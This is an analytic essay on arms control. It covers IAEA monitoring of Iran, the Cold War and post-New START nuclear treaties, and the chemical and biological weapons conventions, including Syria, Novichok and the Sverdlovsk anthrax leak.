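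Iran is still a member, but inspectors have lost track of its most dangerous material. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day. On 13 June Israel began a bombing campaign against Iran's nuclear sites, which the United States joined, and the visit never took place. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

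Inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station since the bombing, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026). By the agency's last estimate, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That amount contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. The agency assumes that a bomb takes about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so Iran could make roughly ten bombs if it enriched the material further. Nobody outside Iran has been able to check the stockpile since June 2025.

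At a November 2026 meeting of the agency's board, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran replies that it can't discuss inspections while the US president threatens to attack its nuclear sites again. The United States and Israel had carried out further strikes in February 2026, killing Iran's supreme leader. Iran also complains that the United States is offering up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and it wants assurances that inspectors' findings will stay confidential.

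This is a severe case of Coe and Vaynman's problem that inspectors see too much, since anyone who learned where the Isfahan plant was could pass its location to an attacker. But a government secretly building a bomb would also refuse, so outsiders can infer little about Iran's intentions from its refusal. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, but they also left the agency knowing much less about what remained. Other governments may conclude that admitting inspectors did not protect Iran from attack.

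### Why only nine countries have the bomb

Kennedy's warning drew on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. The study named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually built them, though South Africa later dismantled its six warheads. The other four never did. The list is useful for comparing the usual explanations of why countries do or don't build nuclear weapons, but it is too short to prove any of them.

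All four countries that went without the bomb joined the treaty early, whereas India and Israel never joined, and China and South Africa joined only in the 1990s. But governments that wanted a bomb had good reason to stay out, so this pattern may reflect which countries were already willing to do without nuclear weapons more than the treaty's influence on them.

American protection better explains why Germany, Japan and Australia did not build nuclear weapons, since they could rely on the United States to deter an attack. It does not explain why Sweden, which was neutral, did not build them either, and Britain and France built their own despite being American allies. South Korea shows how protection and pressure can work together. It began a secret weapons programme in the 1970s, when it doubted that American troops would stay. The United States threatened to end its support, and South Korea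 backed down and ratified the treaty in 1975.

That kind of pressure works best when the target depends on the country applying it. The Soviet Union also suppressed its allies' nuclear ambitions. Pakistan and North Korea had less to lose, or were willing to lose more. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, later Pakistan's prime minister, said that his people would eat grass if necessary to get a bomb. Cost can't be the main explanation either, since those two poor countries paid for nuclear weapons while Germany and Japan chose not to build them.

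Export controls made a bomb slower and riskier to build. After India tested a device in 1974, countries that sold nuclear technology agreed on a list of items they would export only under safeguards. The CIA had expected that up to ten more countries might follow India, but only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did.

Robichaud thinks most governments weighed the costs and benefits of the bomb and decided against it. Sweden fits this account. It studied nuclear weapons seriously in the 1950s, but many Swedes came to think that a small arsenal would take money from the rest of the armed forces and make the country a target. A sceptic might conclude that the treaty restrained only countries that did not want the weapon.

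Whether a country wants the bomb depends partly on whether its neighbours have it. Many states seem to be in a trust dilemma, content to forgo the bomb as long as inspections assure them that their rivals have forgone it too. Argentina and Brazil, for example, had competing nuclear programmes and now inspect each other's facilities. A regional treaty banning nuclear weapons, opened for signature in 1967, now covers all 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean.

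The treaty therefore probably had an effect, but mostly on countries that already had protection or faced no enemy that made a bomb seem essential. Robichaud suspects that the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons mattered even more than the guarantees, controls and threats. He notes that leaders who learned what a nuclear war would involve often recoiled from it. They could react that way because they valued human lives, whatever they thought about humanity's place in nature.

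### Counting missiles, then warheads

The United States and the Soviet Union each had far more nuclear weapons than any country the Non-Proliferation Treaty was meant to restrain. They began by limiting what satellites could count. In 1972 their Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced an interim agreement that froze silos for intercontinental missiles at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The agreement also capped launch tubes on submarines, according to a history by the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington.

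But the agreement did not limit warheads. Both countries fitted their missiles with several warheads each, so the number of warheads kept growing while launchers stayed within the limits. A second agreement, SALT II, would have allowed each side 2,250 missiles and bombers. It never came into force, because President Carter stopped seeking the Senate's approval after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. Both governments said they would observe it anyway, but President Reagan abandoned that policy in 1986.

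| Agreement | In force | Main limit | How the parties checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement | 1972–1977 | Land-based silos and submarine launch tubes | Satellites and other intelligence |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988–2019 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections until 2001, satellites |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Inspections, exchanges of data, satellites |
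| Moscow Treaty | 2003–2011 | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads each by the end of 2012 | No inspections of its own |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers each | Up to 18 inspections a year, exchanges of data, satellites |

The INF Treaty, signed in 1987, went much further than SALT. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, with inspectors from each side checking the other's work. Both armies had wanted these missiles and had deployed many of them in the previous decade or so. The treaty is therefore strong evidence against Gray's view that arms control can never work between rivals. He could answer that relations were already improving under Gorbachev, but the two countries were still enemies, and neither had to destroy the missiles to improve relations.

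INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violations, including placing launchers in Europe that could fire banned missiles. The United States withdrew in August 2019. President Trump also objected that China, which had never been a party, was free to build such missiles. The treaty had lasted 31 years, but after inspections ended it had no way to settle a dispute about cheating.

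START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, limited warheads as well as the missiles and bombers that carried them. It counted every missile of a given type as carrying a fixed number of warheads, however many it actually carried. If that number was ten, 20 missiles counted as 200 warheads. This made checking easy, but the total could be wrong.

New START, signed in 2010, counted the warheads actually on each missile. Each country told the other how many every missile carried. Inspectors could then arrive at short notice, choose one missile and count its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads, so inspectors learned the number without seeing the design. This met both of Coe and Vaynman's requirements, transparency and security.

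The rule for bombers was much looser. Because both countries normally keep their bombers' weapons in storage, each bomber counted as a single warhead, although it could carry as many as 20. Sixty bombers that could each carry 16 weapons, or 960 in all, would have added only 60 to the official total.

### How much the arms treaties changed

When the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union had about 57,000 nuclear weapons between them. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the world had 12,187 in January 2026, almost 86 per cent of them American or Russian. The two arsenals have therefore shrunk by more than four-fifths.

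The treaties were only partly responsible for these reductions. They made the two countries destroy missiles, silos and bombers, but none that came into force required them to destroy warheads. Some of the largest withdrawals happened without a treaty. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw almost all its short-range nuclear weapons from deployment, and Gorbachev made a similar promise eight days later. Together the two countries removed an estimated 18,000 warheads from deployment. Nobody had a right to inspect the results, and it is still unclear whether Russia kept all of its promises.

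New START's effect is easier to see, because its limit evidently held down forces that both governments could have made larger. In the last figures it exchanged with the United States, in September 2022, Russia had 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, according to the Arms Control Association. Many missiles on both sides carry fewer warheads than they could. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), estimates that both deployed arsenals could nearly double if each country loaded everything to its maximum.

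Russia mostly kept to that limit even after it stopped cooperating with the checks. In 2022 it refused to let American inspectors return, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, demanding that the United States stop supporting Ukraine. In its report on 2024, the State Department (2025) listed Russia's failures to allow inspections and share data as violations. But FAS notes that American officials found no large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. Without inspections, the officials relied on intelligence, and judged that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of 2024.

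The two countries' interests explain this behaviour well. If Russia had openly added hundreds of warheads, the United States could have done the same, and neither would have gained much. But a limit that depends on fear of the other side's response gives neither country a right to inspect the other's missiles. It also becomes fragile if either government thinks the other is about to break it.

### After New START

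New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia with no binding limit on their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972. Putin had offered to keep to the main limits for another year. Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Russia then said it would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

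The Trump administration wants a new treaty that also covers Russia's short-range weapons and deals with China's growing arsenal. China has long said that the two largest nuclear powers should cut first. Kristensen and Korda put China's arsenal at about 620 warheads, compared with perhaps 4,400 in Russia's military stockpile. They also estimate that China already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States.

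These disputes also affected the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members met in New York in April and May 2026 for their regular review but failed to agree on a final document, as they had also failed to do in 2015 and 2022. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites.

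The five recognised nuclear powers cooperated only in removing specific disarmament commitments from the draft. This may do more lasting damage than the argument over Iran, because the other members were promised disarmament in exchange for giving up the bomb. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". However, the treaty remains in force, a failed conference does not release anyone from it, and no member has followed North Korea in withdrawing.

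On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They also repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They set no limits, and Putin said that their declaration would not force any country to comply, as Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). One hopeful sign was that Xi's published remarks did not repeat China's usual demand that America and Russia make deep cuts before it would negotiate, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

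Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, suggests that the United States, Russia and China each pledge to deploy no more than 700 long-range missiles and heavy bombers, the former New START limit. By his count, the United States last declared 659 and Russia 540, while China has about 492. None of the three would have to make cuts, and they could verify the numbers by satellite, without inspectors.

The pledge would limit weapons that nobody has yet decided to build, which a sceptic could see as a weakness. Lewis would reply that this is the best time to set a limit, since increases are hard to stop once governments have planned them. A more serious weakness, which also undermined SALT, is that all three countries could stay below 700 and still put more warheads on each missile. Lewis acknowledges this and presents the pledge only as a way to gain time for talks.

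### Whether the public would object to using the bomb

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Tannenwald attributes this partly to a taboo. Survey experiments suggest that many Americans would support a nuclear strike, so a president who ordered one might not face the disgust that voters would feel if most of them shared the taboo.

Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a remote site in Syria. The United States could attack the site with conventional or nuclear missiles, and either strike would kill about 1,000 civilians. Different groups of respondents read different estimates of how likely each strike was to succeed. When both had a 90 per cent chance, about 19 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike had only a 45 per cent chance, about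 half did.

A person who regarded nuclear weapons as unthinkable would not start supporting their use because they worked better. Those who opposed the nuclear strike also tended to worry that it would set a precedent and encourage other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies, which is closer to a calculation than to a taboo. Still, roughly four in five preferred conventional missiles when these worked equally well, so people did have some aversion to nuclear weapons.

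Sagan and Valentino (2017) tested support for a much larger attack in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*. In their scenario, Iran attacks an American warship, the United States invades, and the war reaches a stalemate. Respondents could choose to continue the invasion, which was expected to kill 20,000 American soldiers, or to drop a nuclear bomb on the Iranian city of Mashhad to force a surrender. When the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, about 56 per cent preferred to drop it. When it would kill 2 million, about 48 per cent still did, and nearly 60 per cent said they would approve if the president ordered it.

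These results are hard to reconcile with a deep public taboo, at least in the United States. But the respondents were considering an imaginary war and had to accept the generals' predictions as given. In a real war they would hear from opponents of the strike and from allies who feared retaliation, and they would see pictures of the dead.

The surveys also don't refute Tannenwald's main evidence, which is what officials said to one another in private. An official can find nuclear weapons abhorrent even if most voters don't. But the surveys do weaken the idea that public disgust would stop a president who wanted to use the bomb. In a war like the one Sagan and Valentino describe, restraint would depend mostly on the president and his advisers, and on what they expected other countries to do next.

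## Chemical weapons: a ban with inspectors

Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same ban to all its members. It also has a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

### From Ypres to Geneva

On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German troops opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. The Hague declaration of 1899 covered only projectiles, so Germany could claim it had complied with the wording. The gas opened a gap several kilometres wide, but the Germans had too few reserves nearby to exploit it. Within days soldiers were improvising masks. Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers during the war, roughly 1 per cent of the military dead, and injured around a million more.

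The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Trapp (2019) explains in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that states could still make and store the weapons, and that many reserved the right to use them in some circumstances, such as in reply to an attack. In practice, those states had promised only not to use gas first. The protocol had no inspectors, and the United States and Japan did not ratify it until the 1970s. Rhodes and Kemp (2024) note in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* that it now counts as customary law, which binds even states that never joined.

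### Why armies held back in the Second World War

The main powers either had poison gas when they entered the Second World War or soon made it in large quantities, but they hardly used it on the battlefield. The main exception was Japan, which used gas in China.

Fear of retaliation is a more convincing explanation for Germany's restraint than moral revulsion, because the Nazi government murdered enormous numbers of people with gas in its camps. German chemists had invented the nerve agents tabun and sarin, and the Allies had nothing comparable, but Hitler's advisers wrongly suspected that they did. In July 1944 Churchill dismissed the moral objections and asked his military chiefs to study drenching German cities with gas. They advised against it, partly because Germany could do the same to Britain. Italy and Japan did use gas against Ethiopia and China, which could not retaliate with it.

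Fear of retaliation explains less about the Pacific in 1945. Japan had little ability to retaliate against the United States, and some American planners wanted to use gas on troops dug into caves and bunkers. President Roosevelt had publicly promised in 1943 that his country would not use gas first, and it never did. This restraint fits Price and Tannenwald's view that a norm against gas also discouraged its use.

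Gas was also less useful than its reputation suggested. It depended on the weather, could blow back onto the troops who released it, and slowed an attacking army that had to cross contaminated ground in masks. Against trained troops with good equipment, it mostly made fighting more unpleasant for both sides, though it killed people without masks much more easily. Fear of retaliation probably did most to restrain the European powers, and their doubts about gas made it easier to hold back.

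### A ban on purposes

The 1993 convention defines chemical weapons by their purpose, which closes the Hague loophole. Under this "general purpose criterion", every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A waterworks may keep ten tonnes of chlorine to purify drinking water, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if an air force puts it into bombs. A laboratory that claimed to need ten tonnes of sarin for research would fail on quantity alone. Trapp points out that the ban also covers chemicals that nobody has discovered yet.

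Purpose can be hard to judge. The convention allows police to use tear gas on rioters but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. Rhodes and Kemp report that states disagree about what the law enforcement exception permits, for example whether it covers incapacitating drugs.

Inspectors can't check every toxic chemical in the world, so the convention also lists chemicals in three schedules, which determine how closely they look.

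| Schedule | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemicals with little or no peaceful use | Sarin and mustard gas |
| 2 | Chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both ink and mustard gas |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in large quantities | Phosgene, a First World War gas that now goes into plastics |

Each government must declare the plants that make listed chemicals above certain amounts, and for Schedule 2 chemicals, also the plants that process or consume them. It must also declare many ordinary chemical plants, because a factory that makes pesticides might be able to make nerve agents. These plants generally have to be declared if they make more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals, or more than 30 tonnes of a single one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. Inspectors typically visit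 241 of the declared industrial sites a year. They compare each plant with its declaration, read its records and sometimes take samples.

Trapp, a chemist who advised the negotiators and later worked for the OPCW, explains that inspectors cannot account for chemicals as strictly as the International Atomic Energy Agency accounts for uranium. Industry handles too many chemicals in too many places, so routine inspections rely on risk assessments and spot checks. But inspectors count and seal weapons stockpiles and monitor their destruction.

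The chemical industry's main associations supported the treaty and helped governments test the inspection procedures, even though inspectors might carry off trade secrets. In return, they got rules that let companies cover sensitive equipment and let inspectors set their instruments to report only chemicals relevant to the ban. A country's membership also protected its companies' sales, because the convention restricts trade in listed chemicals between members and countries that stay out. In 1997 the American industry warned the Senate that it could lose as much as $600 million a year in sales if the United States didn't ratify. Supporting the treaty also helped the industry's reputation, since no company wanted people to associate its products with nerve gas.

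### The inspection nobody has requested

Routine inspectors go only to sites that governments have declared. To find hidden weapons, the convention provides for challenge inspection, in which any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes the steps:

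1. The accusing state names the site, explains its suspicion and gives the information behind it.
2. The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 members, has 12 hours to stop the inspection. This takes a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes, so 11 states can keep a request alive.
3. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice of which site the inspectors want to see before they arrive in the country.
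4. The two sides negotiate the boundary of the area. If they can't agree, the accused state's version stands.
5. Inside the boundary, the accused state may remove sensitive papers and cover equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons.

According to Trapp, inspectors must be given access within 120 hours of notification. Five days is quick for diplomacy, but it may be long enough to remove a few lorry-loads of material from the site.

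No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. Greengarden gives several reasons. The accused state might demand an inspection in return. The accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, which may be why the United States never requested an inspection after alleging in 2000 that Iran had thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons. If inspectors found nothing, a guilty state could also claim that they had cleared it.

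Something like this happened at Barzah, a Syrian research centre near Damascus. In January 2017 the OPCW gave notice of an inspection there, under a special decision rather than as a challenge inspection. Syria postponed it, and inspectors arrived more than five weeks after the first notice. They found nothing that broke the rules on that visit or on a second in November. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed the centre, saying that it was part of Syria's chemical weapons programme. The reports of the two visits don't settle whether the three countries hit the wrong building or the inspectors had missed something.

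Greengarden thinks the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection instead. They could have cited public videos of gas attacks to protect their secret sources, and made the request jointly to make retaliation harder. These steps would have answered some of the objections, but videos of an attack don't show where the attacker stores its weapons.

In 2013 the Executive Council gave members an even stronger right in Syria. Inspectors were to visit any site that a member named, and the Council had no power to stop them. According to Trapp, no member used this right either. He thinks states feared the political risks and worried that a failed inspection would discredit the procedure. But Greengarden quotes the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker, who warned that the longer states waited, the more "politically charged" a first request would become.

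### What members destroyed

The convention has 193 members. Egypt, Israel and North Korea are the most important countries outside it. Eight members declared stockpiles, and together they destroyed 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, according to India's national authority for the convention, NACWC. Russia and the United States held more than nine-tenths of the total. On 7 July 2023 workers in Kentucky destroyed the last weapon in the declared stockpiles, an American rocket filled with sarin.

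The convention required members to destroy their chemical weapons by 2007, or by 2012 at the latest with an extension, and Russia and the United States missed both dates. According to Trapp, the other members demanded new timetables, regular reports and visits to the destruction plants, but imposed no penalty and avoided calling the two countries violators. He considers this a model for bringing states back into compliance. It worked because both governments wanted to finish but were short of time, money and safe ways to destroy the weapons.

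The convention probably did more to assure each of the two largest owners of chemical weapons that the other was giving them up than to persuade either that the weapons were of little use. Both may already have been losing interest in them. In 1985, eight years before the convention existed, the US Congress ordered the army to destroy most of its old chemical stockpile. But the United States still had some interest in the weapons, since it began making new nerve gas shells in 1987.

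The total also leaves out weapons that armies buried or abandoned. In November 2026 China complained that Japan had again missed deadlines for destroying the munitions Japanese troops left in China in the Second World War, according to Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026).

### Iraq and Syria

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s, when the Geneva Protocol was the only global ban. Iran reported the attacks, and UN specialists confirmed them from 1984. The Security Council condemned Iraq's use of gas in 1986 but imposed no sanctions, because several of its members preferred Iraq to Iran. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Iraqi Kurdish town of Halabja, killing up to 5,000 people. Iraq had to give up its chemical weapons only after it invaded Kuwait and lost the 1991 war.

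Syria's government began using gas during the civil war that started in 2011. In August 2013 rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs near Damascus, and killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by an American estimate. UN investigators confirmed the use of sarin, but they had no mandate to say who was responsible. Western governments blamed President Bashar al-Assad and threatened to bomb Syria. Russia, his ally, then agreed a plan with the United States under which Syria joined the convention and handed over its weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international mission removed or destroyed them within about a year, while the war continued.

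Assad kept some weapons back and also turned to chlorine, which Syria could legally own for other purposes. Chlorine is heavier than air, so it sinks into the cellars where people shelter from bombs. Greengarden cites research that counted at least 336 chemical attacks during the war and attributed about 98 per cent of them to Assad's side.

By 2014 the OPCW had one team investigating reports of attacks and another looking for gaps in Syria's declaration. But both teams depended on Syria's consent, and member states had not agreed on the teams' rules in advance, so Syria and Russia could dispute their methods as well as their findings. A separate UN and OPCW investigation had the power to identify those responsible. When it blamed Syrian forces for several attacks, Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in the Security Council.

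Members then got around the veto in June 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself identify attackers in Syria. In April 2020 its new team concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* calls this the first time the OPCW's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons. EUNPDC's *Current challenges posed by chemical weapons* recounts that the Executive Council asked Syria to declare what it still had. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021, four years after the attacks, the members suspended its right to vote and hold office in the organisation.

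The United States had responded much faster with force. After a sarin attack killed more than 80 people at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, it fired 59 missiles at the air base that it thought the planes had come from. Syrian aircraft were flying from the base again within hours, and a year later Syria attacked the town of Douma with chlorine. The strikes of April 2018, including the one on Barzah, were a response to that attack.

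Syrian rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government has helped inspectors look for what he hid. In August 2026 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that they were the first chemical weapons destroyed in Syria since 2014. Syria is also preparing to try people linked to Assad's chemical weapons programme, according to CNA's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026).

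The inspectors had therefore been right to doubt the declaration of 2013, but they got the bombs only after a revolution. The rest of the work may now stall for lack of money. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, warns that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

### Novichok and Ukraine

In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Less than six months later somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived, but a woman who came across the discarded poison died. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, from a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret, and OPCW laboratories confirmed their finding. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.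 More than 20 countries expelled a total of about 150 Russian diplomats.

Britain suggested that Russia had an undeclared weapons programme but, Trapp notes, never formally pursued this through the OPCW. It treated the poisoning mainly as a crime and did not request a challenge inspection. An inspection might well have found nothing, since an assassin needs only a few grams.

In 2019 members agreed to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1. The next year somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related nerve agent that was not on the list. German, French and Swedish laboratories detected it, and the OPCW confirmed the result. Using it was still illegal, because the general purpose criterion covers unlisted chemicals. The European Union imposed sanctions on six Russians and a research institute, and Russia again denied responsibility.

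Ukraine's main allegation is that Russian troops drop tear gas into trenches to drive soldiers into the open, where they are easier to shoot. At Ukraine's request, the OPCW had samples from the front analysed, and it confirmed in 2024 and 2025 that they contained CS, a common riot control gas. It did not identify who had used the gas. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of also using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. German and Dutch intelligence services made the same accusation in 2025. Russia denies the accusations and accuses Ukraine of using chemical weapons.

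The United States, Britain and the European Union have imposed sanctions on Russian units and officials over these attacks. In 2023 the OPCW's members declined to re-elect Russia to the Executive Council. None of this threatened Russia's position in the war, and Russia already faced much heavier sanctions for the invasion.

### Inspection, norms and penalties

In all these cases, the attackers used chemicals where they still worked. Masks and protective suits make gas a poor weapon against a well-equipped army, but it can kill families in a cellar, poison a single enemy or force soldiers out of a trench. The claim that states gave up a useless weapon is therefore only half right. It is true of the great powers, which gave up little that would have helped them fight one another, but not of a dictator who was losing a civil war and badly wanted the weapons he gave up, or pretended to give up.

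Inspection worked best when governments cooperated. It gave Russia and the United States good evidence that each was destroying its declared weapons. It did this without general surveillance and, by Rhodes and Kemp's figures, with about 500 staff and an annual budget of around €70 million. Inspection was much worse at finding what a government had hidden. Laboratories were good at identifying a poison, but only after an attack.

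More than 190 countries keep the ban on chemical weapons, although many have the industry to make them. This is better evidence that the norm survives than Syria's and Russia's denials that they used such weapons, since admitting an attack would invite punishment. But most of the countries that keep the ban have no enemy against whom gas would be much use, so the norm doesn't fully explain their compliance.

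Enforcement was the weakest part of the ban. In the repeated game, a cheat is punished once the other side finds out, but Assad's government kept using gas for years after investigators had caught it. Losing a vote in The Hague meant little to a government fighting to survive, and Russia's veto protected it from anything worse in the Security Council. Faster inspections would not have changed that. Syria surrendered most of its stockpile only in 2013, when the United States was threatening to attack and Russia also wanted the weapons gone.

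## Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to make or keep germs and toxins as weapons, but the treaty has no counterpart to the OPCW and no inspectors to check whether they comply. The treaty grew out of a unilateral American decision to give up such weapons.

### Why the United States gave up germ weapons

In early 1969 the United States had stocks of germs to kill people, make them ill and destroy crops. That spring the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of the programme, according to the State Department's guide to the official papers, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. In October the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, summed up the issues in a top secret paper.

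The staff thought a small amount of germs could infect hundreds of square miles, but that nobody could be sure of confining the disease or predicting its effects. They also considered germs a poor deterrent, because an attack would take time to detect and germs used in retaliation would take even longer to make anyone ill. In an all-out nuclear war, germs would probably be redundant. Germs that disabled people without killing them might help against a poor country that had no defences and could not retaliate. The stocks also decayed, and replacing the wheat rust, a crop disease, required 16 tons a year at a cost of $800,000. The staff concluded that lethal germs had "no clearly defined military utility". Every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed keeping a full capability.

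President Nixon announced his decision on 25 November. According to the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the United States would renounce all biological warfare, dispose of its stocks and limit itself to defensive research. It would keep chemical weapons to use in reply to a chemical attack. Nerve agents work quickly on a battlefield, and the threat of retaliation would force an attacker to fight in masks and protective clothing too. As a sceptic about arms control would expect, the United States gave up only the weapon that its armed forces probably wouldn't use.

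But the National Security Council staff also called the political consequences of a full germ warfare capability "unacceptable". Those consequences would follow because other governments and many Americans disapproved of such weapons, so a norm affected the decision even though the staff did not argue in their paper that germ warfare was wrong. Germ weapons were also cheap, and almost any industrial country could produce them. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, argued that a country with nuclear weapons had every reason to discourage a cheap substitute.

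In public, Nixon said that mankind held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction" (quoted in The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, 2026). The decision does not seem to have made a lasting impression on him. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, notes that neither he nor Kissinger mentions it in his memoirs.

### A treaty without inspectors

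Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical weapons at the same time, but in March 1971 it agreed to deal with biological weapons first. The British draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks. American and Soviet negotiators dropped that provision. Under the final text, a member that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto. The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors, and American officials who thought biological weapons had little military value saw little need to insist on inspections.

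Like the later chemical treaty, the convention relies on a general purpose criterion. Richard Guthrie notes in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that analysts widely see this criterion as the key to understanding compliance. But defence is a permitted purpose, and scientists who design a vaccine against an attack may need to study how the attack would work. Nixon's memorandum allowed such research. An outsider who saw this work might not be able to tell whether it was for defence.

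### Biopreparat and Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union joined the treaty and greatly expanded its germ weapons programme. In about 1973 it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that made some vaccines and medicines as a cover for its weapons work. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, later said that at its height it employed more than 30,000 people, roughly half the Soviet programme's workforce, at about 40 sites. Its staff worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. By Alibek's account, a single plant in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year if war threatened.

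The armed forces had their own laboratories. On 2 April 1979, one in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) released anthrax spores into the air. Alibek heard that workers had removed a clogged filter and nobody had replaced it. At least 66 people died over the following weeks. Officials blamed infected meat, and the KGB, the Soviet secret police, took away hospital records.

The meat story was plausible, since livestock in the region did catch anthrax. When the United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, the Soviet government repeated the story. Western scientists disagreed about whether to believe it. Meselson thought it might well be true. In 1988 Soviet doctors came to the United States to present their case.

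Two of the city's pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had meanwhile kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies. These showed that the victims had breathed in the spores rather than eaten them. In May 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, who had run the Communist Party in the region at the time of the outbreak, admitted that the military had caused it.

Meselson took a team to the city the next month to investigate. They interviewed victims' families and mapped where each victim had been in the daytime in early April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cows had died in villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. In 1994 the team published these findings, which contradicted what Meselson had thought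 likely, in the journal *Science*.

### Whether inspectors would have caught it

Investigators could probably have exposed the Sverdlovsk leak within weeks if the treaty had given them access to patients, graves and weather records. Meselson's team did so 13 years later, without most of the hospital files. But proof of the leak would not have shown why the army had anthrax. The Soviet government could have said that it was testing a vaccine, and inspectors would have had to argue that the army had more anthrax than such tests required.

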